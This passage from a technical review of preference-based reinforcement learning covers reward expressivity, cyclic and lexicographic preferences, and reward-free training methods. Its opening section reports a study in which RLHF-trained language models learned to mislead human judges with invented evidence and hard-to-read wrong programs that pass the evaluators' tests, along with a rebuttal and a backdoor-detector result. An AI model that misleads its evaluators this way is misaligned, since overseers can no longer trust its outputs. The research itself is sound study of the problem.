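| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

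When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their wrong programs were harder to read, but could still pass all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute that ordinary training leads to this. They checked the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passages. The language model was given passages cut so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, they lacked the information needed to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can gain approval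 only by making its answers sound correct.

They repeated the training for the general-preference reward with a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The short passages therefore explain only part of the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators face the same limitation.

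The re-run covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. It casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but not on the finding that such models can mislead people. It also suggests that a judge's weaknesses do less harm when the model can do the task, because it can then reliably gain approval by being right.

About a third of the programming problem descriptions were also cut off. The models had to keep their programs short, which may have led to the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

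### Ways to help the judge

A better view can be enough for an expert to catch an error that is visible from some angle. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth, and reports that this addressed the false grasp. It gives no figures on how much the lines improved people's judgements.

Tools help only as far as the judge knows how to use them. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run any test they liked. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with greater variety, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points. In the pilot study, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, while the benchmark's test suites averaged 34. In one comparison, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's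 tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

Another idea is to use the model's internal activity to detect bad outputs. Wen and colleagues tried this, and their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

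Other AI systems can assist the judge by criticising an answer, debating it or generating tests. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such assistance had not measured how well it worked on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones judges most need help finding.

Wen and colleagues got better results when they trained models on true correctness. The models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. But this method replaces the judge with a written reward, and someone who can check every answer doesn't need rankings. A developer who can check only some outcomes can still use that sample to measure how often the judges are wrong.

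### When judging is easier than solving

Judging a backflip is much easier than producing one because everything that matters happens on the screen within two seconds. Comfort in an exoskeleton is also easy to judge because the wearer can feel it after a few steps. But if the goal is recovery from a stroke, the benefit may take months to appear, and preferring the easiest gait could even hinder recovery.

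For questions about long passages, judging can take as much work as solving. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. People without a time limit had worked out the correct answers. So people could solve this task but couldn't judge it reliably in the time they had, which is the reverse of what preference-based learning assumes.

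A program is easier to reject than to approve, because one failed test shows that it's wrong, while passing a few tests doesn't show that it's right. Judging a program is therefore much easier than writing one as long as the errors are obvious, but training for approval tends to remove the obvious errors first.

None of these experiments with people involved a swarm, which is what Akrour and colleagues designed their method for. In their 2011 experiment with two robots, a person could probably tell a run in which the robots jointly explored 50 floor tiles from one in which they explored 200, but would probably struggle to tell 150 from 170, especially from memory. Software that coloured in the explored tiles on an overhead video would make the comparison easy, but it could also count the tiles and rank the runs without an expert.

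## Rankings that no utility function of this kind can fit

The 2011 utility function cannot reproduce some rankings because it is a weighted sum of time fractions. This is true even if the expert sees every detail of a run, remembers all the earlier runs and never makes a mistake.

### Two rooms and two actions

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms and either sweeps or mops in each. The expert wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Each combination of room and action has its own sensorimotor state. The robot has four possible policies:

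| Policy | Sweeping room 1 | Mopping room 1 | Sweeping room 2 | Mopping room 2 | Expert's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep both | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | lower |
| Mop both | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | lower |
| Sweep 1, mop 2 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | higher |
| Mop 1, sweep 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | higher |

The rows for the two higher-ranked policies add up to ½ in every column, and so do the rows for the two lower-ranked policies. A weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total utility, whatever the weights. To fit the ranking, it would have to give each higher-ranked policy more utility than each lower-ranked one, which would make the first pair's total higher. No set of weights can therefore fit this ranking, though there are usually many that fit.

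The fitting program still returns an answer because it allows slack. If the weights put "sweep 1, mop 2" above "sweep both", they put "mop 1, sweep 2" below "mop both" by the same amount, and the other two constraints conflict in the same way. The total slack is therefore at least 4, and weights of zero achieve that minimum. The program returns those weights, so the robot learns nothing from the four correct answers.

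An expert who compares each run only with the best so far, as in the 2012 method, may never run into this problem. Suppose the robot first sweeps both rooms, then sweeps room 1 and mops room 2, then mops both. With a high C, the expert's two answers give w = (1, −1, −1, 1). "Sweep 1, mop 2" then has a utility of 1, and sweeping both rooms or mopping both has a utility of 0. "Mop 1, sweep 2" gets −1, which is wrong, but the robot already has a policy that the expert likes.

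### Which rankings a reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-state example of this form and proves that no reward for states and actions can fit it, even if the robot's actions affect which state comes next or later rewards count for less. The proof relies on the standard result that a robot can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving with every change. In the two-room example, any single change to one of the expert's favourites leads to sweeping both rooms or mopping both, so the robot can't get from one favourite to the other without passing through a worse policy. If the two favourites tie for best, both actions are optimal in each room, so all four policies are equally good.

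"Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason. The four policies that satisfy it differ from one another in every square. Another of their examples is less troubling, because it ranks two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches, so an expert who watches runs could not tell them apart. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this example and starts instead from preferences over what actually happens.

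Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a partial order over policies, in which some pairs may be unranked, it works as follows:

1. The program calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving later steps less weight.
2. It treats the reward for each state and action as an unknown. Each ranked pair becomes an inequality that requires the better policy's return to exceed the other's by at least ε.
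3. It solves the inequalities by linear programming. If no solution has an ε above zero, no reward fits the order.

These are essentially the 2011 ordering constraints without slack, so a similar check could detect contradictions that slack hides. The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of ranked policies, but it needs a model of the environment. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is another reason to doubt that a utility function learned in one arena will work in another.

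### Adding memory or a non-linear utility

A reward can express "always move in the same direction" if the robot's state includes its previous move, because the reward can then be 1 for repeating that move. In the two-room example, the reward can be 1 for doing something different from last time. But the number of states grows quickly as the robot remembers more moves. A grid of 25 squares with four possible moves has 100 states if the robot remembers one move and 25,600 if it remembers five. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

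*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) tested a preference about timing on simulated robots. A program ranked runs with more reward higher, as long as the reward collected in the last quarter of the run stayed below a limit. A robot that collects reward at an even pace can earn at most four times the limit. To earn more, it has to collect reward faster early on and then more slowly in the last quarter. Robots trained on a learned reward for single steps often struggled to earn more than four times the limit, but those trained directly on comparisons, by a method explained below, did so consistently.

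A non-linear utility can solve the two-room problem without memory. Multiplying the share of time spent sweeping by the share spent mopping gives ¼ for the expert's favourites and 0 for the other two policies. A related solution is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some set of separate rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state).

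The 2011 search scores finished runs, so it could use a non-linear utility without changes to the search. But with 1,000 sensorimotor states, a utility that included the product of each pair would need 499,500 weights for those products. The faster planning methods of 2013 and 2014 also rely on splitting the utility into a reward for each step, which would no longer be possible.

### Risk

Suppose one policy spends half of every run near the goal, while another spends the whole run there in half of its runs and never gets there in the rest. Their average descriptions are identical, so a weighted sum rates them equally, although a cautious expert would prefer the first. Taking the square root of the fraction of each run spent near the goal before averaging would give the first policy 0.71 and the second 0.5.

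*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that changing the reward for each step cannot have the same effect as such a curve. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the robot has already collected, but a reward for the current state and action doesn't depend on the past. There are exceptions in environments where only some trajectories are possible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to use them.

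A preference can also concern what the robot could have done. For example, an expert may want the robot always to be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Each environment has a reward that expresses this preference, but no single reward expresses it in all environments.

### Goals in order of priority

Skalse and Abate show that when there are several goals, a single reward can rank policies correctly only if the expert's preferences amount to a weighted sum of the goals. This rules out absolute priorities, except in trivial cases. For example, a doctor might compare treatments first by how safe they keep the patient's blood count, and consider tumour size only when two treatments are about equally safe. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by the second letter only when the first letters match.

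Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fit several rewards in order of priority. With two rewards, the probability that the expert prefers run x is

P(x preferred) = P(x better on r₁) + P(no significant difference on r₁) · P(x better on r₂)

P(x better on r₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*d*₁ − ε₁)))

Here *d*₁ is x's lead on the first reward, ε₁ is the threshold for a significant lead, and α sets how consistent the expert is. The second reward has its own lead and threshold. The program uses only the preferences to learn the rewards, the thresholds and which goal comes first.

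They tested this on simulated cancer treatment, with a simulated expert that gave white blood cell count priority over tumour size. After 1,000 comparisons, the lexicographic model predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. This difference is small, given that the expert's preferences also came from a lexicographic model. The resulting treatments differed more, which shows that a reward can predict most comparisons correctly and still lead to noticeably worse treatment. The simulated expert preferred the best possible policy to the single-reward policy 82% of the time, and to the lexicographic policy 62% of the time, although the second figure varied by about 16 points between repetitions.

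Hüyük and colleagues also studied real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. They treated each transplant as showing a preference for the recipient over the other patients waiting, which gave about 2.45 million preferences in all. Under the single reward, a day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need. In the lexicographic model, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits the actual procedure, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets clinicians decline an organ that would bring too little benefit. The priority given to need therefore comes at least partly from the rules, and the data don't show how an individual doctor would rank patients.

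### Cyclic preferences

Priorities with thresholds can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an expert prefers the faster of two maze runs, but prefers the smoother one if their times differ by less than ten seconds. Run A takes 100 seconds and is smooth, run B takes 94 seconds and is a little jerky, and run C takes 88 seconds and is very jerky. The expert prefers A to B and B to C because they are smoother, but prefers C to A because it is 12 seconds faster. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar numerical example.

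No utility function can represent this cycle, even one that is non-linear or has memory, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

The majority preferences of several experts can also form a cycle, even when no single expert's preferences do. If three experts rank the runs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can represent the majority's preferences exactly when they contain no such cycle.

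Three experts who rank three runs at random produce a cycle one time in 18, on average. Liu and colleagues show that as the number of options grows, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1, even if some options tend to rank higher than others. But their model draws each ranking at random, and experts who share a goal should agree much more often.

The Bradley–Terry model can go wrong even without a majority cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which about 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted model ranks B first because B beats C by so much. Under Bradley–Terry, 60% for A over B and 88% for B over C would imply that 92% prefer A to C. This pattern can arise when B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantages are easy to overlook. *What Does Preference Learning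 Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the fit as a projection, meaning that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the preferences, even if no such model matches them.

### Racing policies against one another

Policies can form a cycle even if one expert ranks single runs perfectly consistently. Suppose a river has nine states and the expert always prefers the run that gets further. Each of three policies stops at one of three states, with equal probability:

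| Policy | Possible stopping states | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A gets further than B in five of the nine combinations of outcomes. B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often.

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compare policies by how often their runs win, without fitting a utility function. They use an evolution strategy that produces seven policies in each round and keeps the best three. It needs only the order of the policies, which they determine by a race:

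1. The program runs each policy that is still in question once more and compares its runs with those of the others. If neither of two runs is better, each policy gets half a win.
2. For each pair of policies, the program calculates the share of wins and a margin of error. It considers the pair settled once the range of likely values excludes 50%.
3. It counts how many other policies each one beats. The race ends when the settled pairs determine the best three, or when it reaches the limit on runs.

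With *K* policies, *n* runs of each so far, a limit of *N* runs and an allowed error probability of δ, the basic margin is

√( ln(2*K*²*N*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With seven policies, a limit of 100 runs and a δ of 0.2, the margin is still 23 percentage points after 100 runs. A policy would have to win at least 73% of its comparisons with another for the race to rank the two, so the race could not separate the three river policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues narrow the margin somewhat with a less cautious correction.

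If the limit on runs is high enough, the race selects from the Smith set with probability at least 1 − δ. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. If it has more than three members, all the selected policies belong to it; otherwise, the selection includes all its members. The three river policies would form the Smith set if they were the best available. Since each beats one of the others, the race provides no basis for preferring any one of them.

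Comparing 100 runs of one policy with 100 of another takes up to 10,000 judgements, so in practice a program has to make them. In the experiments, a fixed rule compared simulated cancer treatments. It ranked a patient who survived above one who died. It ranked one survivor above another if the first did at least as well on both toxicity and tumour size. Otherwise the two survivors were incomparable, as were any two patients who died. The rule therefore did not require weighing toxicity against tumour size or assigning a number to a death.

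After 10,000 simulated treatments, no competing method beat racing on all three of toxicity, tumour size and death rate. In a second, less deadly version of the simulation, racing and another preference-based method scored no better than fixed or random doses on the written reward, which assigned −60 to a death, but more patients survived under these two methods than under any other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues take this as a sign that the written reward failed to capture the real goal. The result shows how much the choice of −60 matters, although we should expect a rule that puts survival first to do well on survival.

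### Mixing policies so that none wins on average

A robot that chooses among the three river policies at random, with equal probability, wins half of its comparisons on average against any of them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a mixture that no other policy beats on average. This mixture, also called a von Neumann winner or maximal lottery, is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player with the preferred run wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if one option beats all the others, the mixture consists of that option alone.

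Swamy and colleagues find such a mixture by comparing each new run of a single policy with a queue of 10 to 100 of its recent runs. The new run's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins, divided equally among its steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses this reward to improve the policy. The reward keeps changing because the runs in the queue improve as well.

In one test, three simulated groups of judges each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. Swamy and colleagues' method found almost exactly the right mixture of three options, while a learned reward always led to a single option. But when some of the comparisons were wrong, their method did noticeably worse than a learned reward on some tasks. They attribute the difference to the reward model averaging out errors. Their method also needs many comparisons for every run, and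 computer programs supplied all of them.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Google DeepMind, applies the idea to language models. A neural network estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and the language model is trained to win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, the solution is either a single answer that beats every other by majority or a mixture of at least three answers. They consider the mixture an advantage because it preserves minority preferences that training on a single reward tends to eliminate. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

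A mixture of policies makes sense when a system serves people with different tastes, since each group then gets what it likes some of the time. It is less useful to a single expert who wants a robot to cross a maze, because any of the policies in the cycle would probably be good enough.

### How often the limits matter

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real tasks are probably easier to express, because the policies that satisfy a person usually have something in common.

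The limits also apply more to ranking policies than to identifying the best one. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They still consider the full ranking important, because a search in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and depends on how the reward ranks the others. The results on cancer treatment support this concern, though only in simulation.

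The clearest practical failure so far is the double backflip described earlier, which an agent could not learn from a reward without memory. The 2011 description also ignores order, so this limit probably affects robots more often than cyclic rankings do.

The best evidence for cycles comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Xing found a cyclic pattern in the votes that was too strong to be sampling noise. But these votes come from many people judging answers to different questions, so they don't show that any one person has cyclic preferences. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological research from 1969 as evidence that individuals can have such preferences.

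Developers can also treat cycles as faults in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or giving less weight to comparisons that form cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human-verified answers, then training an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests models that can represent cycles by using artificial cycles, built from answers that were each better than another in a different respect.

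When AI models act as judges, cycles seem to become rarer as the models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles across 20 models on one set of questions. The correlation was weaker without the models that strongly favoured either the first answer or the second because of its position, so some of the cycles reflect the order in which the answers were shown.

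None of these studies measured how often one expert's rankings of a robot's runs form a cycle. In the maze example, the cycle arose because the expert ignored small time differences, so a robot that chose any of the three runs would be at most 12 seconds slower than the fastest.

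## Comparing whole policies or shorter pieces of behaviour

An expert who compares two whole runs in the maze watches 4,000 time steps and gives one answer. The answer reflects how both runs ended, but it contains at most one bit of information and doesn't show which steps made one run better. In the same time, the expert could compare 100 pairs of 20-step segments and give an answer about a specific piece of behaviour each time. But an expert who sees only a segment has to guess what happens after it.

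The mountain car task shows how this guess can go wrong. The car is too weak to drive straight up the mountain, so it must first reverse up the slope behind it to gain speed. Suppose car A reverses for 20 steps, then drives forwards and reaches the top at step 70. Car B drives straight at the mountain, gets partway up and rocks back and forth until the run ends at step 200. Each car loses one point per step.

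| What the expert compares | Car A | Car B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs, by total points | −70 | −200 | A |
| First 20 steps, by total points | −20 | −20 | neither |
| First 20 steps, by distance to the top | moves away | moves closer | B |
| First 20 steps, by where they lead | arrives 50 steps later | never arrives | A |

An expert who doesn't know that reversing can help will probably judge short pieces of behaviour by distance and teach the program that reversing is bad. Comparing whole runs avoids this mistake, but a single answer doesn't show whether A won because it reversed or because of something it did later.

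### How long a segment should be

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) models this guess by assuming that the expert adds the rewards in a segment to a forecast of what the same policy will collect afterwards. Without discounting, a perfect forecast gives car A −20 − 50 = −70 and car B −20 − 180 = −200, the same totals as the whole runs. The expert needs to know less than in the regret model described earlier, because they only have to predict how the policy on the screen will continue and don't need to know the best possible policy.

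Forecasts can be wrong, however. Assmus and colleagues derive a limit on the error in estimating a policy's value from segments of *L* steps:

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · √(*L* · ln(2/δ) / *N*) + γ^(*L*−1) · ν

*N* is the total number of steps the expert watches, γ is the discount factor, ν is the largest possible error in a forecast, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term grows with *L* because the expert sees fewer segments when each one is longer. The second term shrinks because the forecast then covers later rewards, which count for less.

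For example, suppose γ is 0.9, δ is 5% and *N* is 100,000. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a policy's value is at most 10, and a forecast can be off by 2.

| Segment length | Error from having few segments | Error from forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 36 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The best length here is about 36 steps, but it falls to 23 if the expert has time to watch only a tenth as many steps. Assmus and colleagues saw the same pattern with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the best length rose as they let the simulated expert watch more.

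### Comparing actions

Cheng and colleagues (2011) presented a method for judging single actions by finished runs. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) extended it in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*. They use chess to explain how judging an action differs from judging a run. Commentators mark moves as good or bad, and separately mark which side has the better position. The only move that prevents immediate defeat is very good even if the position stays poor, and a move that overlooks a checkmate is bad even if the player is still winning.

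Their method starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a state from a set of samples and tries two actions there. After each action, it follows the current policy to the end of the run.
2. It compares the two finished runs and repeats this several times. It records a preference for one action only if that action won significantly more often.
3. From all the recorded preferences, it trains a label ranker, which puts the available actions in order for any given state. The new policy always takes the top action.

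The label ranker contains a separate model for each pair of actions. Each model votes, and the action with the most votes comes first.

This gives credit to a specific action without asking anyone to foresee its consequences. But the program has to return to the same state repeatedly, which requires a simulator. The result also depends on the current policy. In the mountain car problem, for example, reversing looks better than driving forwards only if the current policy then uses the speed gained.

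An older version of this procedure could learn from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. The new version learns from pairs of actions, so it can use a state where any two actions clearly differ, even if both are mediocre. In a mountain car task with nine throttle levels, the older version could use 15% of the sampled states and the new one 54%. As the number of actions rose to 17, the new version's success rate stayed about the same while the older one's fell. Both versions used numerical rewards in this test.

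For the simulated cancer treatment, Fürnkranz and colleagues used no numerical reward. A policy chose one of four doses each month for six months. The program ranked treatments by the survival-first rule described earlier, which leaves some pairs unranked. To compare two doses in one state, it compared 10 pairs of complete treatments. Four doses form six pairs, so comparing them all in one state took 60 comparisons.

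The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones. It led to a significantly lower death rate than giving every patient the same dose throughout or choosing doses at random. No random mixture of the constant doses did better on both toxicity and tumour size. These are weak baselines, since a constant dose can't respond to the patient's condition. The experiment shows that the method can find a sensible treatment without assigning a numerical value to a death, but it doesn't show that this treatment is better than one learned from a written reward.

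Recent papers disagree about how practical it is to ask people to judge single moments. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that comparing single states can be easy, since a person looks at one frame of a video game instead of a whole video. *RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes robot policies, considers it too laborious to label every action. It asks about whole runs and assumes that each step of the better run is likely to be better than the matching step of the other. Both papers can be right, because one frame is quick to judge but a run contains thousands. The assumption in *RoDiF* avoids labelling each step, but if the better run includes a mistake, the program learns to repeat it.

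### Video clips and a neural reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds. The program learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. People needed a moment to understand any scene, and after that their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time followed this pattern.

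Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's runs and sends them to a person.
3. A neural network, which predicts a reward for each moment, trains on all the answers so far.

The score of a clip is the sum of its predicted rewards, and the network is fitted to the person's answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The model also allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so even the most obvious comparison has a 5% chance of a wrong answer. This accounts for someone pressing the wrong button, which the 2013 ridge model could not do.

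On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward using 700 comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program, it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network also learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which would make the task easier to learn.

The results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 comparisons made by a program instead of people, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but it never did so on Breakout or Space Invaders. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns reward. People rewarded all progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the game's score.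 Judging by visible progress helped here, although in the mountain car problem it would mislead an expert.

The researchers found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2012 and 2014 methods, but less than ten times as much human time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing would cost $25. This made short clips affordable for tasks that need thousands of comparisons.

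### Learning without a reward model

Fitting a reward first and then training a policy on it gives errors two chances to enter. Several methods published in 2023 skip the first stage. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which developers use for language models. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, explain the formula behind it. If training may not move a model too far from its original version, the best policy satisfies

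π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward for answer a to prompt x, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Solving for the reward gives β · ln(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt and cancels when a person compares two of them. The program can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with an expression that uses the model's own probabilities. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first answer's implicit reward is 0.69 higher, and the formula predicts that people will prefer it 67% of the time.

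Zhang and Ying point out that this derivation holds only for single choices or for problems in which actions fully determine the next state. A language model meets the second condition, because its next state is the text so far plus the word just added, but a robot whose wheels sometimes slip does not.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, use a different idea that also works for robots. For each state in a segment, they measure how far the policy's action would be from the recorded one, and they average these distances over the segment. Training then brings the policy closer to the preferred segment than to the other, with the score

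ln( 1 / (1 + e^(*d*⁺ − λ*d*⁻)) )

where *d*⁺ is the distance to the preferred segment and *d*⁻ the distance to the other. With λ at 1, a policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 scores the same as one at 2.2 and 2.5, although the second resembles neither segment. Setting λ to 0.5 fixes this. The expression inside the logarithm is then 0.51 for the first policy and 0.28 for the second.

The method still fits a model of the expert, a network that predicts which of two segments people prefer, and uses its predictions to label pairs from a much larger collection that nobody has ranked. An and colleagues used 100 to 500 human answers per task. On six datasets of simulated walking and running, the method's average score was 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the better of two methods that learned a reward and 85.1 for the better of two that had the true reward. With a simulated robot hand holding a pen, it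 scored 75.7 and beat the methods with the true reward, which reached at most 52.6. An and colleagues think those methods did poorly because it is hard to estimate the value of actions for a hand with 24 joints.

### Labelling a segment with the policy that produced it

Two identical segments can deserve different judgements, depending on what happens next. Suppose car C reverses for 20 steps exactly as car A did, but then keeps reversing and never reaches the top. Those 20 steps were a good start for A but a bad one for C.

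*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction. (Its method is abbreviated PPL, as is preference-based policy learning.) It measures regret as the expected return of the best policy minus the return of the policy that produced the segment. If the best policy takes 70 steps from the start, A's regret at the first step is 0 and C's is 200 − 70 = 130.

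An earlier method, contrastive preference learning, scores each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards, so it gives A and C the same score. If the recorded preferences favour A, they can be fitted only as chance, and the program learns a distorted model of the environment. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch and prevent it by storing each segment with the policy that produced it.

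Their method also learns a policy without a separate reward. They prove that, after the same action, the difference between the best policy's return and another policy's return depends only on how much the two policies differ in the states that follow. Training therefore makes the actions in preferred segments more likely and moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced those segments and away from those that produced the rejected ones. Testing how each policy would continue from every step would take many extra runs, so the program uses the remaining steps of the segment as a sample of that continuation.

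The new method was tested on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. One of the four kinds of dataset mixed runs from policies of different skill and used each segment in only one comparison. On this kind, the average success rate over the tasks was 66% for the new method, 58% for a method that learned a reward, and 40% for contrastive preference learning. But the new method beat the reward-based one on only three of the six. A program judged the comparisons by estimated regret, the quantity the new method assumes people judge by.

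When nobody knows which policy produced a segment, the program can assume it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This assumption did little harm when all the runs were of similar quality, but much more when their quality varied, which is when the policy label matters most. The label doesn't help the expert, who can't tell A from C by watching the first 20 steps.

Part of the argument doesn't apply to language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method and notes that likelihood mismatch doesn't arise there, because once the model has written a word, chance plays no part in the resulting state. The paper keeps the term that compares policies over the following steps and uses it to justify learning from judgements of intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

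### Scoring segments but training on single steps

Most methods that learn a reward from segments then use it to score single steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik et al., 2026) argues that this is a major reason they fail. The expert's answers constrain only the total reward over a segment. If the learned total for a five-step segment is 5, the steps could be worth (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) or (9, −1, −1, −1, −1). The first rewards all five actions, while the last penalises four of them. All three fit the expert's answers equally well, but a policy trained on single steps will learn something different from each.

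The 2011 method avoided this mismatch because it both fitted its utility function to whole runs and used it to score them. The later versions that turned the weights into rewards for single steps could suffer from it.

*PAWS* goes back to scoring the same unit throughout. It works from a fixed collection of segments:

1. The program fits a function A to the expert's comparisons. The score of a segment is the sum of A over its steps.
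2. It gives each segment a weight of e^(A/λ), where A is now the segment's total score.
3. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting each segment according to its weight. Every action in a segment gets the same weight.

The setting λ controls how selective the imitation is. For three segments with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 1 gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight. With λ at 0.5, the best segment gets 87%. The user sets λ indirectly by choosing how many segments should effectively count, and the program finds the matching λ. In the example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effective number from 2.0 to 1.3.

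Taranovic and colleagues compared methods on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. The table shows each method's average success rate. One of the methods is a version that applies the same kind of function to single steps.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the recorded behaviour | 46% | 57% |
| Preference Transformer, with a learned reward | 50% | 74% |
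| Function A used on single steps | 40% | 67% |
| *PAWS* | 51% | 78% |

The difference between the last two rows is the best evidence for their explanation. A second test, in which they trained the function on 64-step segments and then used it on shorter pieces to update the policy, also supports it. The success rate fell from 78% at 64 steps to 70% at 16 and 64% at 8. But with only 50 preferences, *PAWS* had almost no lead over Preference Transformer.

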